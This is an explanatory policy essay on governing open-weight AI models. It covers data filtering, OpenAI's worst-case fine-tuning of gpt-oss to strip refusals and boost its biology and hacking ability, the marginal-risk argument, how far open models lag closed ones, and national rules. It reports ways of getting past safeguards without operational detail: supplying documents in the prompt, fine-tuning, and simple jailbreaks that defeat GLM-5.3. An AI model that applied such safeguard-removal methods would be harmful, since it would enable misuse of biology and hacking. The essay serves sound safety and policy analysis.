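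Filtering has a large gap, because the filtered models could still answer the question when O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant scientific abstract in the prompt. An additional safeguard made this harder, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. The models were also small and weak compared with leading ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering works on a model that can infer missing facts.

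Filtering training data has to be thorough to make a difference. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not reduced this way.

Filtering training data also can't do much about fraud. A model can learn to write a convincing bank notice from any collection of business letters, whereas knowledge of how to grow a virus comes from a small number of technical documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests.

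### Testing the model an attacker could make

Testing the published version of an open-weight model can be badly misleading, because people may remove the model's refusals after release. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways somebody could feasibly modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company did this before releasing gpt-oss.

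They imagined an attacker with expert staff, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained private versions of the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They compared these versions with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

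In OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The hacking version scored below o3 throughout. It completed none of the attacks in simulated computer networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges.

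OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the modified versions did not reach "High", and the company published the weights partly because of these results. No outside body had to approve the release, although Wallace and colleagues thank several outsiders for feedback.

Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated what gpt-oss added to the danger from rival open-weight models, because they did not give those models the same extra training. But they used little training data and simple tools, so a real attacker might do better. OpenAI also had to estimate the worst case with the methods of August 2025, whereas attackers can apply any later method to the same weights. A prudent developer would therefore require a margin of safety below the danger level before releasing a model.

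This kind of test is one of the best candidates for a legal requirement because the developer can do it before release, an outsider can repeat it, and neither has to trace a harmful text. A law that required a million-dollar attack on every model would be expensive for small developers, so the requirement makes sense only for models already near the danger level.

### The case against special restrictions

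In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked lawmakers to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk an open-weight model adds beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as web search. If a criminal can already do the same harm without the model, withholding it does not prevent that harm. By this standard, a model's help with writing a fake bank notice adds almost no risk.

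OpenAI considered marginal risk when deciding whether to release gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release. Withholding gpt-oss would therefore have done little to hinder an attacker who could download the other model.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. Bommasani and colleagues argue that open models support competition, innovation and transparency. AISI warns about the dangers of open-weight models but also lists practical benefits. A hospital or law firm can run one without sending its data to another company, and can rely on the model not changing or disappearing. Researchers can study the weights directly, as AISI's own staff do. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's comparable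 Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

Another objection is that some rules impose duties only a hosted service can meet. Bommasani and colleagues warn that rules on marking outputs and liability for what users do later can especially burden open developers. If a law required every LLM developer to log all use and watermark all outputs, an open-weight developer could comply only by not publishing the weights. The law would in effect ban open weights, even if lawmakers had never decided whether they were dangerous enough to ban.

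Open-weight developers cannot recall a model once they have published it, so they have more reason to test it first than companies that can. This is a good reason to give them different duties that they can carry out before publication, such as worst-case tests and data filtering, but it does not justify exempting them from all duties.

### Why marginal risk is not enough

A rule based only on marginal risk can allow a series of releases that each add little risk but together create a serious danger. Suppose a model that scores 80 on some test can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, and the best open-weight model scores 50. If each new release scores 3 points more than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but the tenth release will score 80.

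Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. One way to do so is to set a threshold of dangerous ability, below which a developer could publish a model's weights freely. If a model came near the threshold, the developer would have to test a modified version. If that version exceeded it, the developer would have to keep the weights private and offer the model only as a hosted service. Most open-weight models would never come near the threshold, so most of the benefits of publishing weights would remain.

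The marginal-risk argument must also account for time, since keeping a closed model's weights private helps only until an open-weight model catches up. Several groups have estimated how long that takes. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of open-weight models on a general index and found when a public closed model had first matched them. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

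The gap is longer for hacking, at six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a comparison for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the finding to 16 October 2026.

| Estimate | What it measures | How far open-weight models trail |
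|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

The estimated lag of open models depends on the test. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The difference may arise because developers can prepare for public questions, knowingly or not. All these estimates measure the gap from models that companies have made available, but the companies may have had stronger ones in private for some time.

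A gap of a few months between a model's limited release and the arrival of a similar model that anyone can download can be valuable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to find over 10,000 weaknesses in important software. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues wrote the report for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, but Anthropic also acknowledged that defenders can use GLM-5.3.

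GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out in June 2026, but CAISI judged that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Defenders used the extra time this gave them. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) had argued that month that freely available models were making it pointless to restrict Mythos, which was too strong a conclusion.

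A delay in publishing weights helps most if software companies can both find weaknesses and get the repairs to users quickly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### Rules that stop at the border

The strongest open-weight models now come from China, so an American rule on publishing weights would not cover them. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's index, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been available for almost four weeks, scored 337. If the United States had blocked Ergo, somebody who wanted to misuse a capable model could have downloaded Kimi instead. The block would have helped only if Ergo was more dangerous than Kimi in some particular area.

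A rule that applied only to American open weights would also have made American companies that wanted to run a model on their own computers more dependent on Chinese developers, whose safeguards the American government cannot set. It would have restricted Ergo, the American model, which was 177 days behind the closed frontier, but not Kimi, the stronger Chinese model, which was 93 days behind.

The same rule would have much more effect on the closed models at the frontier. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 points. If Anthropic published the model's weights, anyone could download a model well ahead of Kimi, and no foreign release could yet replace it. A national threshold is therefore most useful when the country's own models are ahead of every model people can already download, and it prevents less misuse as foreign open-weight models catch up.

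A country can still regulate foreign models when companies offer them inside its borders. It can require a business that offers Kimi as a hosted service to test the model, and a site that distributes the weights to carry out checks. Neither rule affects copies that people already run privately.

Governments can also test foreign open-weight models without the developer's permission, since anyone can download the weights. CAISI and AISI have both done this with GLM-5.2. Hospitals, banks and software companies can use the results to decide which attacks to prepare for, but testing cannot undo the release. To prevent a release, the United States and China would have to agree on a threshold. Both have some reason to agree, because a criminal who downloads a dangerous model can use it against people in either country.
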